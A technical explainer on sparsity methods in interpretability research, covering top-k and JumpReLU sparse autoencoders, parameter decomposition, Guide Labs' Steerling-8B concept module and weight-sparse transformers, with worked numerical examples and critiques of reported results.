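Low reconstruction error is less useful if the errors fall on information that the model needs. Gao and colleagues therefore put the reconstructions back into the language model and measured its loss. With 128 active latents and the same reconstruction error, top-k harmed the model's predictions less than other activation functions. The GPT-2 and GPT-4 results agreed, though the team was less confident in the GPT-4 runs.

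### Dead latents

Dead latents get no gradient from the reconstruction loss, so they can stay unused for the rest of training. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead if it hasn't been active for 10 million tokens. Their baseline ReLU autoencoders had about as many dead latents as their top-k models, or fewer. *Beyond the Hard Budget* (Jacquier, Vakalopoulou and Hosseini, 2026) lists dead latents among the drawbacks of the L1 penalty, but the penalty's shrinkage of activations and indirect control of sparsity are better reasons for the change to top-k.

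The standard remedy is an auxiliary loss, AuxK, which trains the dead latents to reconstruct what the others missed. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a common implementation:

1. Run the autoencoder normally and compute the residual e = x − x̂, where x̂ is the reconstruction.
2. Among the dead latents, take those with the highest scores, up to 256 of them.
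3. Decode these latents by themselves and measure their squared error against e.
4. Divide this error by the variance of e, multiply it by 1/32 and add it to the main loss.

The gradient calculation treats the residual as a constant, so the auxiliary loss can't change the latents that already work. Suppose a dead latent has a score of 0.4 on some input, and the residual has length 1.9 and points in that latent's direction. The squared error is (0.4 − 1.9)² = 2.25, and its slope with respect to the score is −3, so training raises the score. The main loss has a slope of 0 with respect to the same score. In this implementation the encoder applies a ReLU first, so a dead latent with a negative score still gets no gradient on that input.

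Gao and colleagues found that AuxK left almost no dead latents by the end of training. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), which applies top-k to embeddings of scientific abstracts, dead latents appeared only at the smallest budget, k = 16, and all of them revived. In *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025), however, the sparsest autoencoders took much longer to revive their latents, and some never came to use the whole dictionary.

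Counting dead latents can make a dictionary look more evenly used than it is. Baker and Li trained an autoencoder with 2,048 latents and k = 256, so equal use would mean selecting each latent on 12.5% of tokens. Over a million tokens, it selected 99.3% of the latents at least once, but 75.4% of them on less than 1.25% of tokens. This isn't necessarily a fault, since many concepts are rare. Among several versions of the model, those with more rarely used latents tended to reconstruct better.

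### BatchTopK

Top-k gives every token the same number of latents, whether the token is a comma or a technical term. BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda introduced in 2024, keeps the highest scores across a batch, with an average of k per token. Suppose k is 2 and a batch contains two tokens, with scores (3.0, 2.0, 1.9, 0.5) and (2.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.1). BatchTopK keeps the four highest scores, which are 3.0, 2.5, 2.0 and 1.9, so the first token gets three latents and the second gets one.

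The code for a token then depends on which other tokens are in the batch, much as in expert choice routing. After training, researchers remove this dependence by replacing the ranking with one fixed threshold for all latents, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) explain in *Sparse but Wrong*. In the example, any threshold between 0.5 and 1.9 selects the same latents as the ranking.

A fixed threshold does not guarantee the number of active latents. In *SoftSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) trained a BatchTopK autoencoder for an average of 140 latents on one set of images, and it used about 153 on another. On activations from Gemma 2 2B, an autoencoder trained for an average of 80 used about 76. With a fixed threshold, latents also don't compete to be selected, so when a researcher deletes one, no other takes its place.

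### Training a threshold

A JumpReLU autoencoder, which Senthooran Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced in 2024, has a threshold θ for each latent and learns it during training. A latent keeps its score z if z is above θ and outputs 0 otherwise, so there is no shrinkage. The loss adds a penalty for the number of active latents, which researchers call L0. For any one input, both the output and the count are constant in θ except at a jump, so the ordinary gradient is zero. O'Neill and colleagues give the surrogate gradients:

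output: −(θ/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)  
count: −(1/ε) K((z − θ)/ε)

K is a kernel, such as the function that is 1 between −½ and ½ and 0 elsewhere. Only scores in a window of width ε around the threshold θ contribute. With θ = 1.95 and ε = 0.2, the scores 2.0 and 1.9 each give a slope of −9.75 for the output and −5 for the count, while 3.0 and 0.5 give slopes of 0.

These slopes are wrong for any single input, but they estimate the slope of the average over all inputs. If 4% of a latent's scores fall inside the window, the average slope of the count is 0.04 × (−5) = −0.2. Raising the threshold by 0.01 should then switch the latent off on 0.2% of inputs, which is correct if the scores are spread evenly across the window.

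This surrogate also avoids the main bias of the straight-through estimator when the loss is squared error. In a narrow window, about half of the scores are above the threshold and half below, so the gradient averages the slope of the loss with the latent on and the slope with it off. This average is exact for a quadratic loss, as with ReinMax. Narrowing the window brings the estimate closer to the true derivative on average, but makes it noisier because fewer scores contribute. O'Neill and colleagues use a width of 0.001.

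### Three encoders from one step

In *AbsTopK*, published in October 2025, Zhu and colleagues derive the ReLU, JumpReLU and top-k encoders from dictionary learning, which looks for a sparse code z that minimises

½‖x − (Dz + b)‖² + λR(z)

where the columns of D are the dictionary directions and R penalises codes that aren't sparse. The proximal gradient method solves this by repeating two operations. It first moves z a small distance to reduce the reconstruction error. It then replaces the result u with the vector v that minimises ½‖v − u‖² + λR(v), which is called the proximal step. Starting from z = 0 with a step size of 1, the first round gives

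z = prox(Dᵀx − Dᵀb)

This has the form of an encoder, in which a linear function of x passes through a nonlinearity. The encoders used in practice replace Dᵀ and −Dᵀb with weights that training can adjust separately. R determines the nonlinearity. As described earlier, a penalty on the sum of the entries gives a shifted ReLU, a fixed penalty for each nonzero entry gives a fixed threshold (JumpReLU), and a limit of k nonzero entries gives top-k.

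With a penalty of λ for each nonzero entry, the JumpReLU threshold is √(2λ), because keeping an entry u adds λ to the loss and removing it adds ½u². A threshold of 1.95 corresponds to a λ of about 1.9.

A single step can be far from the best sparse code when dictionary directions overlap. For example, with directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), input (1, 0) and no bias, the best code uses only the first direction, with a coefficient of 1. But the first step gives scores of 1 and 0.8, because the second direction partly points the same way as the input. Top-2 keeps both scores and reconstructs the input as (1.64, 0.48). Further steps would correct this, but a standard autoencoder takes only one and relies on learned encoder weights to reduce the error.

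All three versions of R produce only non-negative entries, so a concept with two opposite sides needs two latents. The AbsTopK autoencoder allows negative entries and keeps the k entries with the largest absolute values. With scores of 3.0, −2.5, 1.9 and 0.5 and k = 2, it keeps 3.0 and −2.5, while top-k keeps 3.0 and 1.9. Zhu and colleagues show one latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman" in otherwise identical sentences.

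They compared the three types of autoencoder on four language models. AbsTopK had lower reconstruction error at most sparsity levels. They also used latents to steer models towards refusing harmful requests. On a layer of Qwen3-4B, steering with AbsTopK raised the score on HarmBench, a safety test, from 17.0 to 81.3, compared with 78.2 for top-k. The score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.3 to 75.9 with AbsTopK and to 75.2 with top-k. A simpler method, which needs labelled examples and subtracts the average activations of one group of texts from those of another, did about as well as AbsTopK, scoring 80.6 on HarmBench and 75.8 on MMLU.

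Some of AbsTopK's advantage in reconstruction may come from having more directions to choose from. Each latent can contribute a direction or its opposite, so a dictionary of the same size has twice as many directions, arranged in opposite pairs. This pairing makes sense for "man" and "woman", but many concepts have no natural opposite. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out in another context that the negative of a feature's direction is not guaranteed to correspond to any valid concept.

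### What happens when k is wrong

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that a sparse autoencoder learns the wrong dictionary when k is too small. They therefore consider it a mistake to treat k as a free choice between shorter descriptions and better reconstruction, as researchers often do. They tested this on artificial data generated from known feature directions.

Their first example had five perpendicular features in 20 dimensions. Each was active 40% of the time, so two were active on average. A BatchTopK autoencoder with an average of two active latents recovered all five. They then started another autoencoder at the correct solution but allowed it only 1.8 active latents on average, and training moved it away from that solution. When one feature tended to occur with the other four, the latents for those four came to include part of its direction. When it tended to occur without them, those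 latents included part of the opposite direction.

A small calculation shows why this reduces the error. Suppose features a and b have perpendicular directions and a strength of 1, and the autoencoder may use one latent per input. With correct latents, an input that contains both features has a squared error of 1, because one of them is missing. If the latent for b is tilted by 6° towards a, it becomes the better match for inputs that contain both, and their error falls to 0.79. The error on inputs that contain only b rises from 0 to 0.01. The correct dictionary is therefore not even a local minimum, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove a general version of this result.

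Better reconstruction can therefore indicate a worse dictionary. In a larger test with 50 features, 11 of them active on average, an autoencoder limited to five active latents per input had an error of 2.73. The correct dictionary had an error of 4.88 under the same limit, so it would rank lower on the usual plots of reconstruction against sparsity. With a limit of 18, some latents still mixed features, but many were correct. Lowering the limit gradually from 20 to 11 during training produced the correct features, while raising it from 2 to 11 left many of them wrong.

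The true features of a real model are unknown, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose an indirect check on L0. Mixed latents share components, which makes their directions less perpendicular on average. In the artificial data, the average absolute cosine similarity between directions was lowest at the correct L0. They then trained autoencoders with 32,768 latents on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, and the average similarity rose sharply as L0 fell below about 200. Performance on more than 100 tasks that involve detecting a concept from a few latents also peaked near an L0 of 200. Many published autoencoders have an L0 below 100.

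This evidence is weaker than that from the artificial tests. The similarity curve for one Gemma layer is nearly flat over a wide range, so the check can rule out a very low L0 but can't identify the best one. There may also be no single best L0, since at an L0 of 750 some latents in Gemma seemed to be active too often and others too rarely. JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent, did better than BatchTopK on the detection tasks at high L0.

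A top-k autoencoder also adapts to the k used in training, and its reconstructions get worse if more or fewer latents are kept later. Gao and colleagues reduced this problem by training on a weighted sum of the losses with k and 4k latents, L(k) + L(4k)/8. The resulting code worked with any number of latents, though reconstruction at k itself was slightly worse.

### Letting the input set the budget

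SoftSAE predicts a separate budget for each input. A network with one hidden layer reads the activation x and outputs

k̂ = σ(MLP(x)) · k_max

where σ is the sigmoid and k_max is an upper limit. During training, LapSum provides a soft mask that sums to k̂, so the reconstruction loss has a gradient with respect to the budget. A penalty discourages the average budget from exceeding a target. Near the end of training, Stępień and colleagues freeze the budget network and switch to hard top-k, because at low temperatures the model could hide information in latents with tiny nonzero weights.

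They compared SoftSAE with three other autoencoders on Gemma 2 2B. One was a Matryoshka autoencoder, in which smaller parts of the dictionary must also be able to reconstruct the input by themselves. Absorption, for which lower scores are better, occurs when a general latent stays off because a more specific one has taken over part of its direction. These are the results for a target of 80:

| Autoencoder | Active latents | Variance explained | Absorption |
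|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 80.0 | 0.882 | 0.159 |
| BatchTopK | 75.6 | 0.882 | 0.116 |
| SoftSAE | 74.4 | 0.874 | 0.093 |
| Matryoshka | 75.0 | 0.869 | 0.015 |

SoftSAE had less absorption than BatchTopK but reconstructed slightly less well. The Matryoshka autoencoder had far less absorption at targets of 20, 40 and 80. Stępień and colleagues also report two scores for how cleanly latents separate concepts. According to Baker and Li, David Chanin recommends avoiding both in a 2026 audit, partly because a perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on one of them. SoftSAE took six hours to train on Gemma, and the others took 2.5.

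The predicted budgets seem to follow the complexity of the input. Pictures of a single bird against a plain background got few latents, while crowded scenes and images with text got many. Stępień and colleagues found that covering parts of a complex image with black rectangles lowered the budget, but less than blurring the image or painting over objects with matching background did. They suggest that the network partly treats the rectangles' sharp edges as content.

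### Penalties before the selection

Jacquier and colleagues keep k fixed and bring back a sparsity penalty, which they apply to the scores before the selection. In their first version, the penalty is the sum of the scores that top-k rejects. For the usual example with k = 2, it is 1.9 + 0.5 = 2.4. The penalty lowers the rejected scores, which leaves a clearer gap at the cutoff. It doesn't include the kept values, so it doesn't shrink them directly.

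The second version divides the sum of all the scores by their Euclidean length. The square of this ratio measures the effective number of active latents. It is 1 when only one score is nonzero, 4 when four scores are equal and the rest are zero, and about 3.2 in the example. Scaling all the scores equally doesn't change the ratio, so the penalty concentrates the code on fewer latents without favouring smaller values overall.

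Both penalties apply only to latents that top-k selects for at least one input in the batch. An unselected latent has no reconstruction gradient to counteract the penalty, so the penalty would push it towards zero. Removing this restriction raised the number of dead latents in one configuration from 12 to 2,426 out of 8,192.

Jacquier and colleagues tested the penalties on embeddings from three vision models, using two image collections and k values of 32, 64 and 128. They mainly measured the average similarity between images that activate the same latent. For a vision transformer with k = 32, the first penalty raised this similarity from 0.35 to 0.47 with no loss of reconstruction quality. For the vision model SigLIP2, it rose only from 0.586 to 0.594. The similarity is computed with the same vision model that the autoencoder decomposes, but there was also an improvement when measured with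 image labels. For the vision transformer with k = 32, the average share of a latent's images that came from its most common class rose from 24% to 38%. The second penalty improved these measures less but made the autoencoder more robust to keeping fewer latents than in training. It isn't clear whether either penalty would help on language models.

### Adding noise to the scores

Baker and Li instead tested the variational autoencoder, which adds random noise to each score before top-k selects the largest scores. They hoped the noise would make nearly identical latents hard to distinguish and so favour more general ones. They used a one-layer language model and trained most versions 13 times with different random seeds.

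The noise made the selection mostly random. In a trained top-k autoencoder without noise, the median gap between the last selected score and the first rejected one was 0.0001, while the smallest noise that the method allows has a standard deviation of about 0.05. At a moderate noise level, the sets selected in two runs on the same token had an average overlap (intersection over union) of 0.11, compared with 0.07 for two random sets. The autoencoder explained 90% of the variance without noise, 75% at the lowest noise level and 47% at the moderate level. JumpReLU's selection was much more stable at low noise levels, with an overlap of about 0.7, but JumpReLU still lost accuracy, and at high noise levels it missed its sparsity target.

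With the noise switched off, the variational autoencoder is mathematically the same as a top-k autoencoder with a penalty on the squared values. Two implementations still gave clearly different results until Baker and Li matched five details, including the initial scale of the dictionary. At one stage, the two implementations explained 82.8% and 84.6% of the variance. This gap is larger than several of those between architectures reported above, so small advantages for a new design may come from implementation details.

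### Whether latents are the network's own units

If a network represents its concepts as directions, and only a few are active at a time, a good sparse autoencoder should find them. Tests on artificial data support this. BatchTopK recovered the exact features when the average number of active latents per input was set correctly, and JumpReLU settled near the correct number over a wide range of penalties, even though this number was not specified. In real models, changing latents often changes behaviour in the predicted way, as in the addition experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku.

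The opposing case is that the dictionary depends on choices unrelated to the network. A smaller k can change what each latent means. O'Neill and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose in which autoencoders trained on the same data with different random seeds learned substantially different features. Autoencoders that O'Neill and colleagues trained only on medical text explained up to 20% more variance than general-purpose ones of the same size and found latents for concepts such as infectious mononucleosis. Dictionary size also limits which concepts get latents. O'Neill and colleagues mention that Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough, but an autoencoder with 34 million latents had latents for only about 60% of them.

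An intervention on a latent can succeed even if the latent isn't a unit of the computation, because a latent that mixes a feature with part of a related one will still produce much of the expected effect. The artificial tests rely on the assumptions that features are fixed directions and that the dictionary has a latent for each, which one would need to establish for a real model.

The very small gap at the cutoff in Baker and Li's model suggests that the last few latents selected for a token are close to arbitrary, though their k of 256 was unusually large for a dictionary of 2,048. A strong latent that reappears with different budgets, seeds and training texts is much more likely to reflect the network itself. A latent found in only one autoencoder is less likely to do so, even if its description looks sensible.

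### Decomposing the weights

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction loss also doesn't depend on what the network does with the activations. Parameter decomposition splits up the weights instead. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues, including Lee Sharkey, introduced an attribution-based version in January 2025. It writes all the network's weights θ as a sum of components:

θ = P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

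Each component has the same shape as the full set of weights, so it can span several layers. The method trains the components to meet three conditions. They should add up to the original weights, only a few should be needed for any one input, and each should be simple, meaning its matrices have low rank.

Top-k enforces the second condition. At each training step, the method runs the original network and estimates each component's contribution to the output by multiplying the component by the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. It keeps the components with the largest estimates, an average of k per input, and runs the network again with only those. The loss penalises any difference between the two outputs.

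The estimate can be badly wrong for nonlinear functions. Suppose an attention head gives scores of 4 and 0 to two positions, so the first gets a weight of 0.98. Suppose also that one component of the query matrix is responsible for the whole score of 4. The slope of the weight with respect to that score is only 0.018, so the component's estimated contribution is 4 × 0.018 = 0.07. Removing the component would make the scores equal and lower the weight to 0.5, a change of 0.48. Top-k might therefore discard a component that the head depends on.

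Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey replaced this method in June 2025 with stochastic parameter decomposition. They said that attributions were unreliable and that the earlier method worked only within a narrow range of settings and was especially sensitive to the choice of k. It also needed a lot of memory, because every component was as large as the network. The new method divides each weight matrix into rank-one components, which take far less space and can be grouped into larger mechanisms afterwards.

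A small network learns an importance g between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. The method then multiplies each component by a random mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, one with 0.5 varies between half and full strength, and one with 0 can take any strength up to full. The loss requires the masked network to give the same output as the original, and a penalty pushes the importances down. A component can therefore have an importance of 0 only if weakening or removing it makes little difference to the output.

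The mask has a slope of 1 − r in g, so every component's importance can receive a gradient. There is also no k to choose. Instead, the size of the penalty determines how many components are important, which is the kind of indirect control that top-k had removed from sparse autoencoders. This penalty doesn't cause the same shrinkage, because it applies to the importances, and the components must still add up to the original weights.

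Bushnaq and colleagues tested the method on small networks designed to have known mechanisms. It identified these mechanisms more accurately than the earlier method, did not shrink the weights as the earlier method had, and worked on slightly larger networks. Casper Christensen and Logan Riggs later adapted it to transformers and found components in GPT-2 for concepts such as golf and basketball. That result is harder to check because GPT-2's true mechanisms are not known.

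Random masks can also miss combinations of components that matter. Suppose 1,000 components each have an importance of 0, and 500 of them each add 1 to an output while the other 500 each subtract 1, so they cancel. Under random masks, their total has a standard deviation of about 9. Removing only the components that subtract would change the output by 500, but random sampling would practically never produce that mask.

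## Language models built with a sparse selection inside

Sparse autoencoders and parameter decomposition analyse a network after training, so the network was not trained to rely on the units they find. An alternative is to build the sparse selection into a language model and train the two together. The company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, which Barbiero calls the largest publicly available language model that is interpretable by design. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) describes how it works.

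### The concept module

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. It learns to fill in masked tokens, and it writes text in blocks of 64 tokens whose positions it can fill in any order. Tokens in a block can attend to one another and to earlier blocks, but not to later ones. The rest is an ordinary transformer, up to the final vector h at each position. Before multiplying h by the output matrix W to get the logits, Steerling-8B passes it through a concept module:

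1. A detector scores 33,732 known concepts, which are labelled topics or styles such as Mediterranean cuisine. A sigmoid turns each score into an activation between 0 and 1.
2. Top-k keeps the 32 largest activations.
3. Each remaining activation multiplies a learned vector, the concept's embedding. The sum of these products is k̂.
4. A second detector does the same for 101,196 discovered concepts, which have no labels. It keeps 128 of them, and their sum is û.
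5. The module computes the residual, ε = h − k̂ − û, and multiplies k̂ + û + ε by the output matrix.

The output matrix is linear, so the logit of a token y is

W_y·k̂ + W_y·û + W_y·ε

where W_y is that token's row of W. The first two parts split further into one term for each selected concept, so every logit is a sum of at most 160 concept terms and a residual term. For example, suppose h = (3, 1) and W_y = (1, 2), so the logit is 5. If k̂ = (1.8, 0) and û = (1, 0.5), the residual is (0.2, 0.5). The known concepts then contribute 1.8, the discovered ones 2.0 and the residual 1.2. Guide Labs says that this decomposition involves no approximation, which is true once the selection and the activations are given.

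The sum doesn't explain why the module selected those concepts. That depends on all the attention and MLP layers before it, which are as hard to explain as those of any other transformer. To trace an output to the prompt, Guide Labs uses Integrated Gradients, which moves each token's embedding in steps from the mask token's embedding to its real value and averages the logit's gradients along the way. Training included only the two ends of this path, a mask or a real token, and not the mixtures between them, although Guide Labs says that the model was trained on the states along the path.

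### Subtracting the concepts and adding them back

Barbiero's code for the model computes the concept part `ce`, subtracts it with `Z = Z - ce` and then adds it back with `Z = Z + ce`, so the result is the original Z whatever the value of `ce`. Guide Labs' equations also return the original h for any k̂ and û, because k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h.

In the example, suppose top-k had instead selected an unrelated known concept that gives k̂ = (0, −1.8). The residual becomes (2, 2.3), and the three contributions are −3.6, 2.0 and 6.6, which still sum to 5. As long as the module keeps the whole residual, the logits don't depend on which concepts it selects, and even a random selection would give an exact decomposition. The frozen accounts described earlier have the same weakness. Keeping the whole residual also stops the logits from jumping when one concept displaces another, because the residual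 absorbs the difference.

The gradients also cancel, because raising an entry of k̂ lowers the same entry of ε by the same amount. The selected activations and their embeddings therefore get no gradient from the language-modelling loss. Barbiero's code blocks gradients only where Z enters the detector for discovered concepts, which doesn't prevent the cancellation.

The real training procedure differs in two ways that Barbiero's code leaves out. One is dropout on the residual. In its standard form, dropout multiplies each entry of ε by 0 with probability p and by 1/(1 − p) otherwise. The average multiplier is 1, but in any one training step the parts no longer add up to h. For a small residual, the average loss is approximately

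L(h) + ½ · p/(1 − p) · Σ H_ii ε_i²

where H_ii is the second derivative of the loss with respect to entry i of h. The second term penalises the residual most in the entries where an error would do most harm, so the concepts now get a gradient that pushes them to account for those entries. Guide Labs raised p from 0.1 to 0.3 late in training, which makes p/(1 − p) almost four times as large.

The other difference is teacher forcing, in which training sometimes replaces the model's predictions with correct values. With a certain probability, training builds k̂ from the labelled concepts instead of the predicted ones, and replaces û with the part of h that the labelled concepts leave unexplained. The two replacements sum to h by definition. Both are always used at the start of training, so the output matrix then receives the same vector as in an ordinary language model. Later, when training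 replaces only one of k̂ and û, the total can differ from h and the choice of concepts can affect the prediction.

One measurement shows that the language-modelling loss does train the embeddings of the known concepts. No other pretraining loss can train them, because the concept loss depends only on the activations, which come from a separate matrix, and the two remaining losses update only the part for discovered concepts. If the language-modelling gradient had cancelled too, the embeddings would have stayed close to random. But after pretraining, a language model rated how well the tokens favoured by each embedding matched the concept's label, and the average was 3.73 on a scale from 1 to 5. Guide Labs' *Steerling*, the software package for running the model, doesn't include the training code, so outsiders can't use it to check how much of this gradient comes from each source.

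Top-k causes less trouble here than in an expert layer because the concept loss covers all the known concepts. A detector that wrongly ranks a concept 33rd still gets a gradient from the label. Discovered concepts have no labels, and in the last phase of training Guide Labs also blocks the language-modelling gradient at û. These concepts therefore learn mainly to reconstruct what the known ones leave out, much as a top-k autoencoder would.

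Guide Labs' earlier *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* describes a design without the residual. The output matrix receives only k̂ + û, so every prediction has to pass through the concepts. Guide Labs later compared the two designs in models with about 1 billion parameters and kept the residual because removing it reduced capability too much.

### Labels, data and capability

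To get labelled text for the known concepts, Guide Labs had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the 14 million distinct tags into about 33,000 concepts, and trained a classifier to label the 11 billion passages used for pretraining. The labels that Guide Labs calls ground truth are therefore the output of another model.

Each label applies to a passage, which is typically about 150 tokens long for ordinary text. The concept loss combines the activations k_t at the tokens in the passage into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

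1 − Π_t (1 − k_t)

Activations of 0.6 and 0.5 at two tokens combine to 0.8, while an activation of 0.02 at each of 150 tokens combines to 0.95. A detector can therefore achieve a low loss without locating the concept. Guide Labs later added a smaller dataset with labels for individual tokens.

Pretraining used 1.2 trillion tokens and took 21 days on 320 Nvidia A100 processors. Guide Labs then trained the model on a further 150 billion tokens, a stage it calls mid-training, which fixed several weaknesses and introduced the limits of 32 and 128 concepts. The table compares the final model with others of similar size. The general column averages five benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

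| Model | Training compute | General | Maths | All seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 61.8 | 26.2 | 51.6 |
| Llama 2 7B | about 2× | 64.0 | 8.7 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 64.3 | 11.7 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 66.1 | 50.9 | 61.8 |
| Llama 3 8B | about 16× | 71.1 | 32.4 | 60.0 |

Steerling-8B beats Llama 2 and DeepSeek overall only because of the two maths benchmarks. Mid-training, which included dedicated maths data, raised its score on one of them from 14.0 to 44.4. LLaDA, another diffusion model, scored higher than Steerling-8B on both groups of benchmarks, with about twice the compute.

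Comparing models that differ only in the concept module gives a better measure of how much the module raises the loss. Guide Labs trained such pairs at several sizes and found a small increase that didn't grow with scale. However, the largest models without the module used about 1/760 of Steerling-8B's compute. The smallest models with the module were also at a disadvantage, because the fixed list of concepts took up most of their parameters (89% in the 10-million-parameter model). As Guide Labs acknowledges, this makes the increase in loss appear to shrink faster with scale than it really does. A prediction based on the small models came fairly close to Steerling-8B's loss (2.61, compared with the actual 2.72), but the increase due to the module at 8 billion parameters is still an extrapolation.

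### How much passes through the concepts

The sum is always exact, so the size of the residual matters more. To measure it, Guide Labs adds the absolute contributions of k̂ and û to a logit and divides by the same total with the residual included. In the example above, the original selection scores 3.8/5 = 76% and the unrelated one 46%. Steerling-8B averaged 85.1% on this measure after pretraining and 87.6% after mid-training.

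This measure can overstate the role of the concepts. If the known concepts add 10 to a logit, the discovered ones subtract 10 and the residual adds 5, the measure is 80%, although the concepts cancel out and the net contribution comes entirely from the residual. The measure also counts discovered concepts in full, although they have no meaning fixed in advance. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* interprets them by finding the tokens that each embedding favours.

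Removing the residual is a more direct test, because the logits then depend only on the selected concepts. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the model's February announcement, reports that this had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This doesn't necessarily contradict the decision to keep the residual for capability, because deleting it from a finished model is different from training a model without one. Several of the benchmarks are also multiple-choice, so they may miss damage that would show up in free text.

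Teacher forcing involves a similar compromise. If the language-modelling loss can freely adjust the predicted activations, a concept labelled "sports" may come to carry other information, such as gender, that helps predict the next word. Guide Labs calls this concept leakage. In the small models, reducing the share of teacher forcing below one half made the known embeddings match their labels less well and didn't improve capability. Guide Labs still reduced it to zero during mid-training, because the model has no labels to substitute when it is in use. The rating for the match with the labels was then slightly higher than before, at 3.77.

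### Whether the labels have causal force

*Steerling-8B*, a LessWrong post about the model, argues that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The post calls such training an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the signals used to inspect it.

The objection is valid for the detectors, which recognise known concepts with an AUC of 96.2% (chance is 50%) but could be this accurate even if the model did not use their output. Guide Labs makes the same criticism of probes, the classifiers that other researchers train on a model's activations. The embeddings and the test without the residual are better evidence because they concern the path to the model's output.

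Guide Labs' main reply is that people can control the model through its concepts. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) claims that people can add, remove and combine concepts without retraining, and Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes to fix harmful outputs by suppressing the concepts behind them. To strengthen a concept, the method adds its embedding to the hidden vectors in the later layers. To suppress one, it subtracts the embedding from those vectors and lowers the logits of the tokens that the embedding makes more likely. Lowering logits works in any language model, so successful suppression doesn't show that the concept had caused the output.

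The technical report tested strengthening on 72 random concepts after pretraining. A language model gave each text two ratings from 0 to 2, one for the presence of the concept and one for quality. The last column is the harmonic mean of the two average ratings.

| Method | Concept | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
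| Adding the embedding | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |

Adding a concept's embedding clearly changed what the model wrote, but it lowered the quality of the text, and a simple prompt did better overall. For about a third of the concepts, the concept's own activation stayed near zero however strongly the researchers added its embedding. Guide Labs attributes this to such additions being absent from training. This is possible because the detector and the embedding have separate weights. For example, if a detector's score depends only on the second entry of h and the embedding is (1, 0), adding the embedding doesn't change the score.

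Mid-training included four short phases in which the model learned to respond to added embeddings. In a trial with 10 billion tokens, these phases raised the combined score from 1.09 to 1.19, mostly through better quality, with little change on other benchmarks. The phases make the model easier to control, but the higher score is weak evidence about what the concepts do on ordinary text, because the training directly rewarded the response that the test measures. A better test would remove concepts that the module selected itself, keep the residual fixed, and compare the effect on the following text with the effect of removing other vectors of the same size. The residual must stay fixed because removing a concept would change nothing if the module recomputed the residual.

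### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI apply the selection to the weights, so that each neuron has only a few connections. After every training step, they keep the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

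This avoids the gradient problem of top-k, because the selection happens between training steps and not inside the network. A weight of zero still has an ordinary derivative. If the smallest surviving weight in a matrix is 0.05 and the next step moves a zero weight to 0.06, the 0.06 weight is kept and the 0.05 weight is set to zero. After training, the selected weights are the same for every input, so each sparse matrix is an ordinary fixed tensor. The models also make some selections that depend on the input. In many activation vectors, they keep only about a quarter of the entries, those with the largest absolute values. They still have softmax and other nonlinear functions.

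The researchers trained the models on Python code and looked for the parts responsible for 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right kind of quotation mark. They replaced the activations of as many neurons and other units as possible with their averages while keeping performance on the task. They learned which units to keep using a hard mask with a surrogate gradient. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with the same pretraining loss.

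In the quotation mark task, one neuron in the first MLP detects a quotation mark and another records whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the detector's signal to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. This account traces the computation from the text to the prediction, including why the head attends where it does, which Steerling-8B's concept sum leaves out. However, it covers only one narrow behaviour, while Steerling-8B gives a less complete account for every token.

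Gao and colleagues also estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary models of the same capability, partly because current processors handle scattered nonzero weights poorly. Larger models gave a better balance between capability and circuit size, but the researchers struggled to keep circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also tried training a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, using learned maps to translate activations between them. Changes to interpretable parts of the sparse model then had some of the expected effects in the ordinary one, though they describe these results as preliminary.
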